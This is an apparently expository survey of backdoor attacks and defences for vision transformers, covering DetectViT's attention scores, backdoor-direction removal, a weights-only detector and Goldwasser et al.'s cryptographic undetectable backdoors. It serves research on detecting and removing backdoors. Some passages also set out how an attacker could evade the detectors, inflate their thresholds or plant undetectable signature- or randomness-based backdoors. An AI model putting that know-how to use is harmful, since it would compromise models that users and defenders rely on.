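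DetectViT has one score for each effect. For layer $\ell$ and head $h$, it takes the CLS token's row of the attention table, removes the CLS token's weight on itself, and rescales the rest to sum to one. The result, $a^{(\ell,h)}$, is a list of $N$ numbers, one per patch.

The consistency score measures how similar these lists are across the $H$ heads of a layer. It averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of heads and keeps the highest average that any layer reaches:

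$$c^{(\ell)} = \frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<h'} \cos\!\big(a^{(\ell,h)}, a^{(\ell,h')}\big), \qquad S_{\mathrm{cons}} = \max_{\ell}\, c^{(\ell)}.$$

A ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, so each layer has 66 pairs of heads. The score is at most 1, and a score of 1 would mean that all heads in some layer spread their attention identically.

The second score uses entropy, which measures how spread out a head's attention is. Entropy is zero when all the attention falls on one patch, and it reaches its maximum, $\log N$, when every patch gets the same share. The score is the variance of the entropies within a layer, again at its highest over all layers:

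$$E^{(\ell,h)} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^{(\ell,h)} \log a_i^{(\ell,h)}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{var}} = \max_{\ell}\, \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(E^{(\ell,h)} - \bar{E}^{(\ell)}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{E}^{(\ell)}$ is the mean entropy in the layer.

An invented layer with two heads and four patches shows what each score picks up.

| Image | Attention of head 1 | Attention of head 2 | Similarity | Variance of entropy |
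|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Patch trigger in the fourth patch | 0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Faint trigger everywhere | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The patch trigger makes the heads agree but leaves them equally concentrated. The faint trigger makes one head much more concentrated than the other. Its head similarity of 0.53 would not stand out in a real model, where clean images score much higher. On the CLIP model with BadCLIP, average consistency peaked at 0.878 on clean images and 0.998 on triggered ones. On LLaVA's encoder with BadVision, the entropy variance peaked at 1.037 on clean images and 2.259 on triggered ones.

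Huang and colleagues also tested each score alone. Consistency caught 100% of the triggered images from BadViT and BadCLIP and 90.4% of those from TrojViT, but none from BadVision. Entropy variance caught 96% of BadVision's, 80.35% of BadViT's and 89.52% of BadCLIP's, so an attacker who evades the consistency score still has to evade entropy variance.

### Thresholds from 128 clean images

The defender runs 64 or 128 clean images through the suspect model and computes both scores for each. Each score's threshold is its mean over these images plus three standard deviations, and DetectViT flags any image with a score above its threshold. If clean scores follow a bell curve, each threshold should wrongly flag fewer than 0.15% of clean images.

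The calibration images can come from any source. By default, Huang and colleagues used 128 photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures. On BadViT, the detector then wrongly flagged 1.58% of clean images, about five times as many as the two thresholds together should allow. The clean test scores closely followed a bell curve, so the shape of the distribution doesn't explain this. The more likely cause is that wildlife photographs give somewhat different scores from the images the model later receives.

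The FPR depends strongly on the source of the images. Huang and colleagues tried seven sources, and the table shows the FPR with 128 images from the default source and the range of FPRs across the other six.

| Attack on the model | FPR, iNaturalist | FPR, six other sources |
|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 1.58% | 1.92% to 9.39% |
| TrojViT | 5.94% | 3.66% to 13.73% |
| BadCLIP | 0.17% | 2.65% to 8.52% |
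| BadVision | 3.00% | 0.16% to 5.84% |

The paper's headline FPR of 0.17% on BadCLIP is thus a best case, since every other source gave an FPR at least 15 times as high. The TPR hardly varied, staying at 100% on BadViT and BadCLIP with every source and never falling below 88% on the other two. A user who has clean images of the kind the model will process should probably calibrate on those instead.

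### Results against five other detectors

Three of the five rival detectors need a class label: Patch processing and Scale-Up, both described earlier, and TeCo. TeCo degrades the image in several ways, such as blurring it, and checks how consistently these changes affect the label.

The other two methods, DeDe and BackdoorIDS, use the encoder's embedding. DeDe trains a second network to reconstruct images from their embeddings and flags images it reconstructs badly. BackdoorIDS, an earlier method from the same group, divides the image into 256 squares and masks them one by one in random order. It stops after masking three quarters of them, because heavier masking makes even clean embeddings jump. A clustering algorithm then groups the whole sequence of embeddings. It uses the first five to set how close together embeddings must be to count as similar, because a single-patch trigger has only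 a 2% chance of being masked that early. A clean image should form one cluster, while a triggered image should form a second because its embedding jumps when the trigger stops working.

Huang and colleagues tested DetectViT against BadViT in a DeiT-Tiny trained on Caltech-101, TrojViT in a DeiT-Small trained on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, BadCLIP in a CLIP model, and BadVision in LLaVA's encoder. They put the trigger on 5% of the test images. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR.

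| Attack | TeCo | Scale-Up | Patch processing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS | DetectViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 77.95% / 61.86% | 88.65% / 30.66% | 90.61% / 18.42% | 63.97% / 23.29% | 80.79% / 9.73% | 100.00% / 1.58% |
| TrojViT | 55.00% / 51.76% | 85.00% / 41.98% | 87.60% / 21.44% | 50.20% / 25.80% | 5.00% / 10.84% | 90.80% / 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | 99.20% / 39.52% | 91.84% / 65.03% | 86.97% / 26.78% | 55.12% / 27.97% | 93.24% / 16.88% | 100.00% / 0.17% |
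| BadVision | – | – | – | 7.00% / 29.68% | 96.00% / 15.96% | 96.00% / 3.00% |

DetectViT had the best TPR on every attack, tying with BackdoorIDS on BadVision, and always had the lowest FPR. The BadVision test used only 100 triggered images, so the true detection rate could be from 90% to 98%. DetectViT was also the fastest, at 0.012 to 0.023 seconds per image, and most of that time is spent running the model, which the user needs to do anyway. BackdoorIDS took 0.17 to 3.35 seconds, and TeCo took up to 4.29.

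Five further attacks gave similar results. Among them, Low-Frequency hides its trigger in gradual variations of brightness and colour. Label-Consistent poisons training data without changing any labels. Blended-Optimized tunes a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

| Attack | DetectViT | Patch processing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.37% / 5.33% | 85.44% / 21.58% | 99.21% / 23.13% | 96.04% / 17.12% |
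| DRUPE | 95.57% / 4.42% | 75.95% / 23.68% | 97.94% / 27.37% | 95.09% / 22.11% |
| Low-Frequency | 93.40% / 7.11% | 100.00% / 17.05% | 0.00% / 30.33% | 0.00% / 26.00% |
| Label-Consistent | 94.00% / 6.52% | 0.00% / 20.21% | 78.60% / 25.52% | 14.60% / 25.47% |
| Blended-Optimized | 99.08% / 0.64% | 88.20% / 20.86% | 73.44% / 23.98% | 44.96% / 12.78% |

The entropy variance accounted for almost all of the detection of DRUPE, although one would expect the consistency score to catch its patch trigger. DRUPE's training spreads out the triggered embeddings, which Huang and colleagues say lowers the agreement between heads and makes their concentration more uneven.

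They also conclude from the two zeros for Low-Frequency that such triggers leave the embedding largely indistinguishable from a clean one. I think the zeros instead show that both detectors could tell triggered images from clean ones but tested for the wrong kind of abnormality. If BackdoorIDS could not distinguish them, it would have flagged about 26% of both. DeDe's AUROC was 0.00, so it rated practically every triggered image as less suspicious than every clean one. A rule that also flagged unusually low scores would have caught this attack.

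Dong (2025), in *Compliance Vulnerabilities and Test-time Governance in Transformers*, instead applies the final classifier after every layer to see which class scores highest at each depth. On a clean image, the correct class usually takes the lead only in the last few layers, whereas on a triggered image the target class leads from the start. Dong's method penalises any class that scores above average in most layers, which lowers the target class's score and often restores the true label.

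DetectViT caught 98.5% to 100% of images with BadNets triggers on three datasets. It wrongly changed the label of about 1% of clean images on the two easier datasets and 16.5% on the 200-class one. These errors come from images that the model finds easy, because one class leads early in those images too. In one test with a BadNets backdoor, accuracy on clean images of the target class fell to 37.81%. A second check, which repeats the procedure on a noisy copy of each suspicious image, raised it to 80.72%. Dong assumes an attacker who controls training, but none of the seven attacks tested is designed to keep the target class from leading until the last layers.

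### Why two retests of patch processing disagree

Patch processing caught 90.61% of BadViT's triggered images in Huang and colleagues' tests. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it caught 35.4% on the ten-class subset of ImageNet, 0.54% on CIFAR-10, and none on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. A third set of figures, in Dong's thesis, matches the original results of Doan and colleagues to the second decimal place and is probably a copy, so it doesn't help resolve the disagreement.

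Huang and colleagues tested a DeiT-Tiny on 101 classes, while Liu and colleagues tested a ViT-Base on four other datasets. Judging by the published numbers, two settings could make a detector fail, though the difference in models and datasets alone wouldn't.

The shuffling half of patch processing may have failed in Liu and colleagues' tests. Each half should flag up to a tenth of clean images. Huang and colleagues measured false positive rates of 17% to 27%, as one would expect if both halves were flagging images, but the average in Liu and colleagues' tests was 9.79%, about what one half would produce. In the AIBA tests, the shuffling half couldn't flag anything because calibration had set its threshold to zero. The same failure would explain Liu and colleagues' average, and also why they caught at most 4.4% of images with WaNet's warp, the kind of trigger that shuffling is meant to detect.

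The other factor is how much of the image the dropping test removes. Doan and colleagues got their best results by dropping a tenth of the squares. Liu and colleagues report that dropping squares cut BadViT's ASR to 54.2% on the ten-class subset, which suggests that they removed nearly half. Heavy dropping also makes many clean images change label, and the threshold depends on the tenth of clean images that change most often. If those images change label in at least 15 of 20 trials, a triggered image that changes in nine passes the test, even though it changes far more often than a typical clean image.

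I think these two settings could produce most of the gap, but I'm relying on published averages, and Liu and colleagues may have used a different share of squares for detection than for measuring ASR. Running both sets of models with the same grid and the same share would test this. Until then, a low detection rate for patch processing in a paper about a new attack is weak evidence of stealth, unless the detector catches a plain BadNets patch in the same paper.

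### One hundred triggered images in a million

In Huang and colleagues' tests, one image in 20 carried a trigger. In real use, triggered images would probably be much rarer. If a share $\pi$ of all images is triggered, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}.$$

The BadViT test set has 458 triggered and 8,686 clean images. At DetectViT's detection and false-alarm rates, it would flag all 458 triggered images and about 137 clean ones, so 77% of the flagged images are triggered. The next table applies the same rates to a million images, of which 100 are triggered.

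| Detector and attack | Triggered images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectViT, BadCLIP | 100 | 1,700 | 5.6% |
| DetectViT, BadViT | 100 | 15,800 | 0.63% |
| DetectViT, BadVision | 96 | 30,000 | 0.32% |
| DetectViT, TrojViT | 91 | 59,400 | 0.15% |
| Patch processing, BadViT | 91 | 184,200 | 0.05% |

A person who reviewed every BadViT alarm would look at about 159 images to find one with a trigger. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.01%. A higher threshold might achieve that for BadViT and BadCLIP, where the scores of clean and triggered images hardly overlap. But 128 calibration images are too few to set that threshold. The defender would have to estimate the score that only one clean image in 10,000 exceeds, which takes tens of thousands of clean images.

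The false alarms matter less if responding to them takes little work. The user could send the 1.6% of images that DetectViT flags to a slower second detector, such as patch processing. At 0.67 seconds per image, that would take about three hours for 15,900 images. If the two detectors' errors were unrelated, the second check would leave about 2,900 false alarms and 91 hits. Their errors may well be related, though, since an unusual clean image could confuse both.

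### Can an attacker avoid the scores?

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and adds a loss term during training that penalises one or both scores. They conclude that the scores are "unavoidable fingerprints of ViT backdoors" and that an attacker can't suppress them without destroying the attack. The table shows their results. I calculated the last column from the others. It shows the share of triggered images that fool the model without raising an alarm, which is what the attacker cares about.

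| Attack | Penalised score | TPR | ASR | Clean accuracy | Succeed unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | None | 100% | 100% | 83.04% | 0% |
| BadViT | Consistency | 100% | 99.84% | 81.67% | 0% |
| BadViT | Both | 100% | 100% | 40.66% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | None | 100% | 99.99% | 61.39% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | Consistency | 100% | 99.96% | 61.06% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.32% | 14.93% | 61.42% | about 15% |
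| BadVision | None | 96% | 99% | 85.40 (caption score) | 3% to 4% |
| BadVision | Entropy variance | 0% | 35% | 85.20 (caption score) | 35% |
| BadVision | Both | 0% | 11% | 83.00 (caption score) | 11% |
| TrojViT | Either setting | 90.80% | 100% | 85.17% | about 9% |

The strongest support for the claim comes from BadViT. When the attacker penalised the consistency score, the heads' concentration became uneven, and the detector caught every triggered image using the entropy variance. Penalising both scores halved clean accuracy, which any user would notice, and the detector still caught every triggered image. It also caught every triggered image for BadCLIP when the attacker penalised only the consistency score.

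The BadVision results contradict the claim. When the attack included a penalty on entropy variance, DetectViT caught none of the 100 triggered images, and the model still described the attacker's picture for 35 of them. Caption quality on clean images hardly changed. The attack's success rate fell by about two thirds, but the number of unnoticed successes rose from three or four to 35. An attacker who can submit several images needs only one to work. If each succeeds independently with a probability of 35%, at least one of five works about 88% of the time. For BadCLIP, penalising both scores raised unnoticed successes from none to about 15%.

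The BadVision result may not contradict the claim. Liu and Zhang found that a noise pattern similar to BadVision's fooled LLaVA in 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the dataset, even with a clean encoder. The penalty may therefore have removed most of the backdoor and left a trigger that works as an adversarial example. The claim about backdoors would then hold, but the user would still get a false caption and no warning.

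The TrojViT rows are identical because the attacker in this version changes only the classification head. The scores depend on the encoder's attention, so a penalty during training can't change them. Huang and colleagues take the unchanged result as a sign that the detector also works on triggers that merely influence attention, such as adversarial examples. The result does show that, but it doesn't test an adaptive attacker, who would try to evade DetectViT by redesigning the trigger, which TrojViT optimises to attract attention.

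The experiments also leave out some obvious strategies, such as a penalty that stops once the scores fall below the thresholds, which is all an attacker needs. This might preserve more of the ASR than the tested penalties, which push the scores as low as they will go. In the BadVision test, the thresholds may leave room for this, because the detector flagged none of the 1,900 clean images either.

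An attacker could also raise the thresholds, because the defender computes them from the suspect model's own scores on clean images, and the attacker trained that model. On the model with BadViT, the consistency score averages at least 0.84 on clean images. If the attacker trained the model so that these scores varied more, with a standard deviation above about 0.053, the threshold would exceed 1, the highest possible score, and no image could exceed it. On the model with TrojViT, a standard deviation of about 0.023 would be enough. The entropy variance has no such limit, but its threshold would also rise if its values varied more.

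### Attacks outside the tests

Huang and colleagues didn't run DetectViT on AIBA, PASTA or DF-LoGiT, the three attacks that would test the claim hardest. BadViT, TrojViT and BadCLIP start with a conspicuous patch, designed in the first two to capture attention. Penalising the model afterwards for unusual attention conflicts with the trigger. AIBA and PASTA avoid that conflict by starting with a trigger that needs no extra attention.

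PASTA should be the harder of the two to detect. Both scores depend only on attention weights, so if every head's weights stayed the same with and without the trigger, a triggered image would get the same score as its clean original. PASTA's loss pushes the weights toward this. Whether that is enough to evade detection depends on how evenly the loss constrains individual heads, because the average over heads can stay normal while the heads become less alike.

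DF-LoGiT looks easier to detect. Its single-trigger version makes one head in the first layer concentrate on the trigger patch. DeiT-Small has six heads per layer. If one had an entropy near zero and the other five about 4, the variance across heads would be about 2.2. That is close to the 2.26 that BadVision's triggered images reached on LLaVA's encoder, where clean images averaged 1.04. The estimate is rough, and clean images on DeiT-Small may already score that high in some other layer.

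Huang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of DetectViT. It can't detect a backdoor whose trigger is a natural feature absent from the training data, because the attacker adds nothing to the image that could disturb the attention heads. They note that other test-time detectors have the same problem. DetectViT also needs a CLS token, since both scores start from that token's attention. Some ViTs average the patch tokens instead of using a CLS token, and they leave those models to future work.

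## Backdoor directions: looking for the trigger inside the model

If a trigger changes a ViT's prediction, it must also change the vector passed to the classifier, even when the attacker keeps the attention weights normal. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (March 2026), Karayalçin and colleagues looked for that change directly. They assumed they knew the trigger, which a real user normally doesn't, because they mainly wanted to find out how a backdoor works inside a ViT.

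### One vector for the trigger

Take $m$ clean images $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and paste the trigger on a copy of each. With $a^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the model's activations after layer $\ell$, the backdoor direction is the average difference between the two versions:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(a^{(\ell)}(T(x_i)) - a^{(\ell)}(x_i)\Big).$$

Both images in a pair show the same object, so most of what the model computes about the object cancels out. The average keeps the shift that the trigger causes consistently across images. Karayalçin and colleagues calculate this average either for the CLS token alone, which has 768 numbers in a ViT-Base, or for all 197 tokens together, about 151,000 numbers.

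Steering tests whether the difference between averages affects the prediction or is only a side effect. The researcher adds $r^{(\ell)}$ to the activations of a clean image, or subtracts it from those of a triggered one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the direction carries the backdoor, the clean image should get the attacker's label and the triggered image should lose it. The researchers found that these interventions changed the backdoor's behaviour consistently across datasets and attacks.

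### Removing the direction from the weights

Steering acts on one image at a time. Weight orthogonalisation, a technique from research on language models, changes the model permanently. Let $\hat{r}$ be the backdoor direction scaled to length 1, and $W$ a matrix whose output the model adds to the tokens. The edit replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} W .$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}W$ gives the component of the matrix's output along $\hat{r}$, which the subtraction removes. In two dimensions, if $\hat{r}$ is $(1, 0)$ and the original output is $(3, 5)$, the edited output is $(0, 5)$. After the edit, these matrices can no longer add anything to a token along $\hat{r}$, but the rest of their output stays the same. The edit requires no retraining and doesn't slow the model down.

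Karayalçin and colleagues report results for 33 backdoored models from the public collection described in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Removing the direction cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and left clean accuracy near 82%. The edited models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly.

The next table shows the effect on individual models, all trained on CIFAR-100 with 5% of the data poisoned. The TrojanNN attack uses a visible patch, and the BPP attack reduces the number of colours in the image. SSBA is another name for ISSBA. The last column gives the share of clean images from the attacker's target class that the model still classifies correctly.

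| Attack | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Triggered images classified correctly, after | Target class recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7% → 0.0% | 81.5% → 81.8% | 80.7% | 91% → 70% |
| TrojanNN | 99.7% → 0.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% | 55.7% | 90% → 0% |
| Blended | 99.5% → 53.9% | 82.5% → 81.9% | 22.8% | 92% → 81% |
| WaNet | 75.8% → 0.0% | 71.4% → 70.9% | 69.8% | 75% → 14% |
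| SSBA | 98.0% → 0.1% | 82.3% → 82.8% | 73.6% | 89% → 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% → 0.0% | 71.9% → 71.7% | 64.0% | 73% → 38% |

The exception is Blended on CIFAR-100, where more than half of the triggered images still got the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, only a few models kept an attack success rate (ASR) above 1%.

The average of 97.7% seems to leave out the weakest backdoors. The three BadNets models on CIFAR-100 had ASRs of 39.5%, 78.7% and 85.8%, which would pull the average of 33 models below 97.7% even if all the others were at 100%. Leaving them out doesn't make the method look better, because removal cut the ASR of all three to 0.3% or less.

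The damage to the target class is more serious. After the edit, the TrojanNN model misclassified every clean image of that class. Clean accuracy barely reflects this, because losing one of 100 classes lowers it by at most one point. A likely reason for the loss is that the backdoor direction overlaps with the features the model uses to recognise the target class, so the edit removes both. If the target class were stop signs, repairing the model this way could leave it unable to recognise them.

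The same measurements suggest that a user with labelled test images could check for a backdoor without the trigger, by looking for a class that the model assigns too often. Before the edit, only 50% of the clean images that the SSBA model put in the target class belonged there, compared with 58% for BadNets and 48% for WaNet. The check would have missed the Blended model, where 90% belonged there, and a model without a backdoor can also assign one class too often.

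### Patch triggers arrive late, spread-out triggers early

Karayalçin and colleagues also steered the model at each layer separately, which shows which tokens carry the trigger's signal at each depth. With BadNets, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but steering only the CLS token worked only in the last few. With WaNet, steering all tokens began to work a few layers in, and steering only the CLS token worked from about the middle of the network.

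The researchers' explanation is that a warp or a faint pattern over the whole image changes every patch a little, so the model can detect it in each token separately and pass it to the CLS token early. They argue that a patch trigger sits in one place, so the model needs a mechanism that depends on position to detect it, and the signal stays in the patch tokens until near the end of the network.

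The pattern also held for DeiT-Small and for Swin-Small, which has no CLS token, so the researchers averaged all its tokens instead.

An experiment with adversarial examples supports the same conclusion. The researchers changed each pixel value in 3,200 clean images by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 to make the model misclassify them. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting shift in the CLS token and the backdoor direction. The table covers the images that the model then assigned to the attacker's target class, for CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoned data.

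| Layer | BadNets | TrojanNN | WaNet | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

For WaNet and BPP, the similarity jumped at the sixth layer and stayed high, so the search for an adversarial example had largely rediscovered the backdoor. For the two patch attacks, the similarity stayed low until the final layers. The search could change pixels only slightly, so it couldn't produce a visible patch.

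This might let a defender estimate the backdoor direction without the trigger, at least for BPP, where the model assigned 41% of the altered images to the target class. For WaNet the share was 4%, and the search led to some other classes about as often, so the defender wouldn't know which class to suspect. Karayalçin and colleagues leave finding the direction without the trigger to future work.

### A detector that reads only the weights

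Spread-out triggers show up in a ViT's early layers, which led to a detector that needs no images. A clean ViT normally determines the class in its last layers, so its early layers shouldn't push tokens strongly towards any one class. A backdoor that acts early may do so and leave a trace in the early weights.

Let $c_i$ be the row of the classification head that produces the score for class $i$, and $W^{(\ell)}$ the matrix that produces layer $\ell$'s output. The product $c_i^{\top}W^{(\ell)}$ shows how strongly the layer can push towards class $i$. For the first $n$ layers, the detector adds up the large values:

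$$v_i^{(\ell)} = \big|c_i^{\top}W^{(\ell)}\big|, \qquad s_i = \sum_{\ell \le n}\;\sum_{j:\; v_{ij}^{(\ell)} > t} v_{ij}^{(\ell)},$$

where $t$ is a threshold. (The study's printed formula only counts these values, but its description adds them up.) The detector then asks whether the highest-scoring class stands apart from the rest:

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max\big(\text{standard deviation of the other scores},\; t\big)} .$$

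A $Z$ above 3 marks the model as backdoored and names the suspected target class. The whole check takes about a minute per model.

| Attack | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Slight warp of the whole image | The true target class stood out at many settings |
| BPP | Fewer colours | Easy to detect |
| SSBA | Faint pattern, different for each image | Often borderline |
| TrojanNN | Visible patch | No clear sign of a backdoor |

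These results were roughly the same across datasets and poisoning rates. The detector is therefore a useful complement to patch blocking, which did little against WaNet.

Karayalçin and colleagues show $Z$ for many combinations of $n$ and $t$ but give neither a TPR nor an FPR, so the error rates are unknown. A user has to choose one combination in advance or try several, which raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of 20 settings wrongly flagged 1% of honest models, a user who rejected a model on any alarm could reject up to 20% of honest models. The formula also compares the top class only with the runner-up, so a model with two target classes might pass.

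The detector's two clear successes were on models that a comparison with the architecture's normal accuracy would also have exposed. Wu and colleagues' ordinary ViT-Base reaches 84.59% on CIFAR-100, while the WaNet and BPP models in the removal table reach only 71.4% and 71.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the WaNet model with 10% poisoned data scored 62.7%, against 76.98% for the ordinary one. It is still unknown whether the detector works on a spread-out trigger that lowers the model's accuracy by only a point or two.

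It would probably also miss DF-LoGiT, a backdoor that Shen and colleagues write directly into the weights, because it doesn't push the model towards the target class until the last layer.

### Defences built for convolutional networks

One argument for studying ViTs from the inside is that defences built for CNNs work much less well on them. Karayalçin and colleagues cite the journal version of *BackdoorBench* (2025) as evidence. In that paper, Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defence on three CNNs and a ViT-Base, and published the full results on an online leaderboard. Their analysis of how defences behave mostly uses a single CNN.

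That analysis does identify one structural obstacle to using some pruning defences on ViTs. ANP, EP and BNP rely on batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over many images. Standard ViTs use a different kind of normalisation, so these three defences don't apply to them without changes.

*SoK* gives more direct figures, though it shares two authors with the study of backdoor directions. It tested Trap and Replace, a training-time defence, on CIFAR-100. The ASR fell to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a CNN, but only to about 51% on a ViT-Base, which *SoK* attributes to the defence being tuned for CNNs. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, many defences preserved the CNNs' accuracy but reduced the ViT's.

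The gap isn't universal. On ImageNet, nearly every defence failed on every architecture, either leaving the backdoor in place or ruining the model. Only Meta-Sift worked, bringing the ASR to 1% or less and doing well on the ViT too. It filters the data before training starts, so it can't help someone who has only a checkpoint.

Defences can sometimes be adapted to ViTs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that adds a side branch to the network as a decoy for the backdoor. For ViTs, the defence uses six Transformer blocks instead of the convolutional branch, to match the model's features better.

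### Would the method survive an attacker who expects it?

The collection that Karayalçin and colleagues used includes attacks in which the attacker controls training. Wu and colleagues class BadNets, Blended and SSBA as data poisoning, but in WaNet, BPP, TrojanNN and Input-aware, the attacker controls both the data and the training process. Although these attackers nominally have full control of training, all four attacks date from 2022 or earlier, so their designers couldn't have planned for this inspection. Wu and colleagues also used a basic training recipe.

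Pretraining may have helped too. The ordinary ViT-Base in the benchmark reaches 96.56% on CIFAR-10, against 92% to 94% for the three CNNs, which suggests that it began from weights pretrained on a larger dataset. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* observes that when an attacker fine-tunes a clean pretrained model on poisoned data, the backdoor knowledge is separate from the model's other knowledge from the start. A backdoor added to a pretrained model should be easier to isolate as a single direction than one learned alongside the model's other abilities.

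Karayalçin and colleagues concede that an attacker who controls training could evade the detector fairly easily. The attacker could penalise the early-layer scores during training, just as PASTA penalises unusual attention. *SoK* describes one existing attack, Grond, as stealthy in the image, the model's features and its weights at once. Only about 58% of the defence papers reviewed in *SoK* consider an attacker who adapts to the defence.

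Removal is harder to evade completely, because any trigger that changes the class must change the activations, and a defender who has the trigger can measure the average change. But that average captures the backdoor well only if the trigger shifts most images in roughly the same way. DRUPE already trains an encoder to scatter its triggered embeddings. An attacker could try to scatter the shifts as well, so that removing one direction would leave much of the backdoor working. Nobody has tested removal against such an attacker, but Blended kept an ASR of 53.9% on CIFAR-100 without any attempt at evasion, so there is little reason to expect the 6.7% average ASR to hold.

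An attacker may not need to do that, since the defender can't compute the direction without knowing the trigger. The defender might obtain a trigger after an attack, for example if DetectViT flagged an image with a visible patch. They could then cut out the patch, paste it onto clean images and compute the direction. A warp or a faint pattern is much harder to recover, because the defender has no clean original to compare with the flagged image.

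A defender also cannot count on finding the trigger by studying the weights more closely, because cryptographic methods can produce backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

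## Cryptographic backdoors that no efficient test can detect

DetectViT and the weights-only detector each look for one kind of trace, so an attacker who knows the trace can try not to leave it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some models can contain backdoors that no practical test can detect, provided that certain problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers assume. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then charges applicants for advice on which small details to change so that the model approves them.

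### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor here consists of two algorithms. The first trains a two-class model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model puts it in the other class. The change can differ between inputs, so the attacker doesn't need a fixed pattern such as a sticker.

Let $h$ be a model from an honest training algorithm and $\tilde h$ a model from the attacker's version of it. A test $A$ outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

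$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}.$$

An efficient test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, such as the key length. A negligible amount shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that parameter. The first probability is the test's false positive rate and the second is its true positive rate, so no efficient test can do noticeably better than flagging models at random.

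Undetectability has two main versions, which differ in what the tester can see. In black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, like a customer of a cloud service. In white-box undetectability, the tester also has the architecture and every weight, like someone who has downloaded a checkpoint.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a backdoor as non-replicable if seeing many of its triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new triggered input. The backdoors in the ViT attacks described so far are replicable. For example, anyone who recovers a BadNets patch can paste it on another image.

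### A signature hidden in the input

The first construction works for any classifier, including a ViT. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a private key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable time without the private key.

The attacker treats each input as three parts: a signature $\sigma$ of $n$ bits, one bit $y$ for the desired answer, and the rest, $w$. The backdoored model is

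$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To activate the backdoor, the attacker chooses $y$, signs $w$ and $y$ together, and writes the result into the input, changing at most $n+1$ positions. An ordinary input practically never contains a valid signature, so clean accuracy stays the same. A tester could see a difference only by submitting an input with a valid signature, which requires forging one. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because the signature covers $w$ and is invalid on an input with a different $w$.

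A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. A 2,048-bit signature and the answer bit would occupy about 1.4% of them, and if each bit changed a value by one step out of 255, nobody would see the change. But a single wrong bit invalidates the signature, so compressing or photographing the image would probably disable the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would make the trigger less fragile.

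This backdoor is undetectable only by black-box tests. Someone who examines the network may recognise the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

Retraining may not remove the backdoor either. The signature check always fails on ordinary inputs, so training on them doesn't change the check's weights. The paper also proves a more general result, using three copies of a network whose majority vote decides the output. Changing any one weight can affect at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and gradient descent changes none of the weights. A user would easily notice this version, because retraining would have no effect at all.

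Neither result covers fine-pruning. The neuron that activates on a valid signature is dormant on all clean images, so pruning dormant neurons could disconnect the backdoor even though no black-box test can find it.

### Tampering with the random numbers

The second construction is undetectable even to white-box tests, but it applies only to a particular kind of network. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer and computes

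$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$.

The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot s$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn:

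$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)+2\pi\cdot 3.5\big)=-\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big).$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the predicted class flips whatever the output weights are. The attacker can therefore use exactly the training data and algorithm the customer asked for and tamper only with the random number generator.

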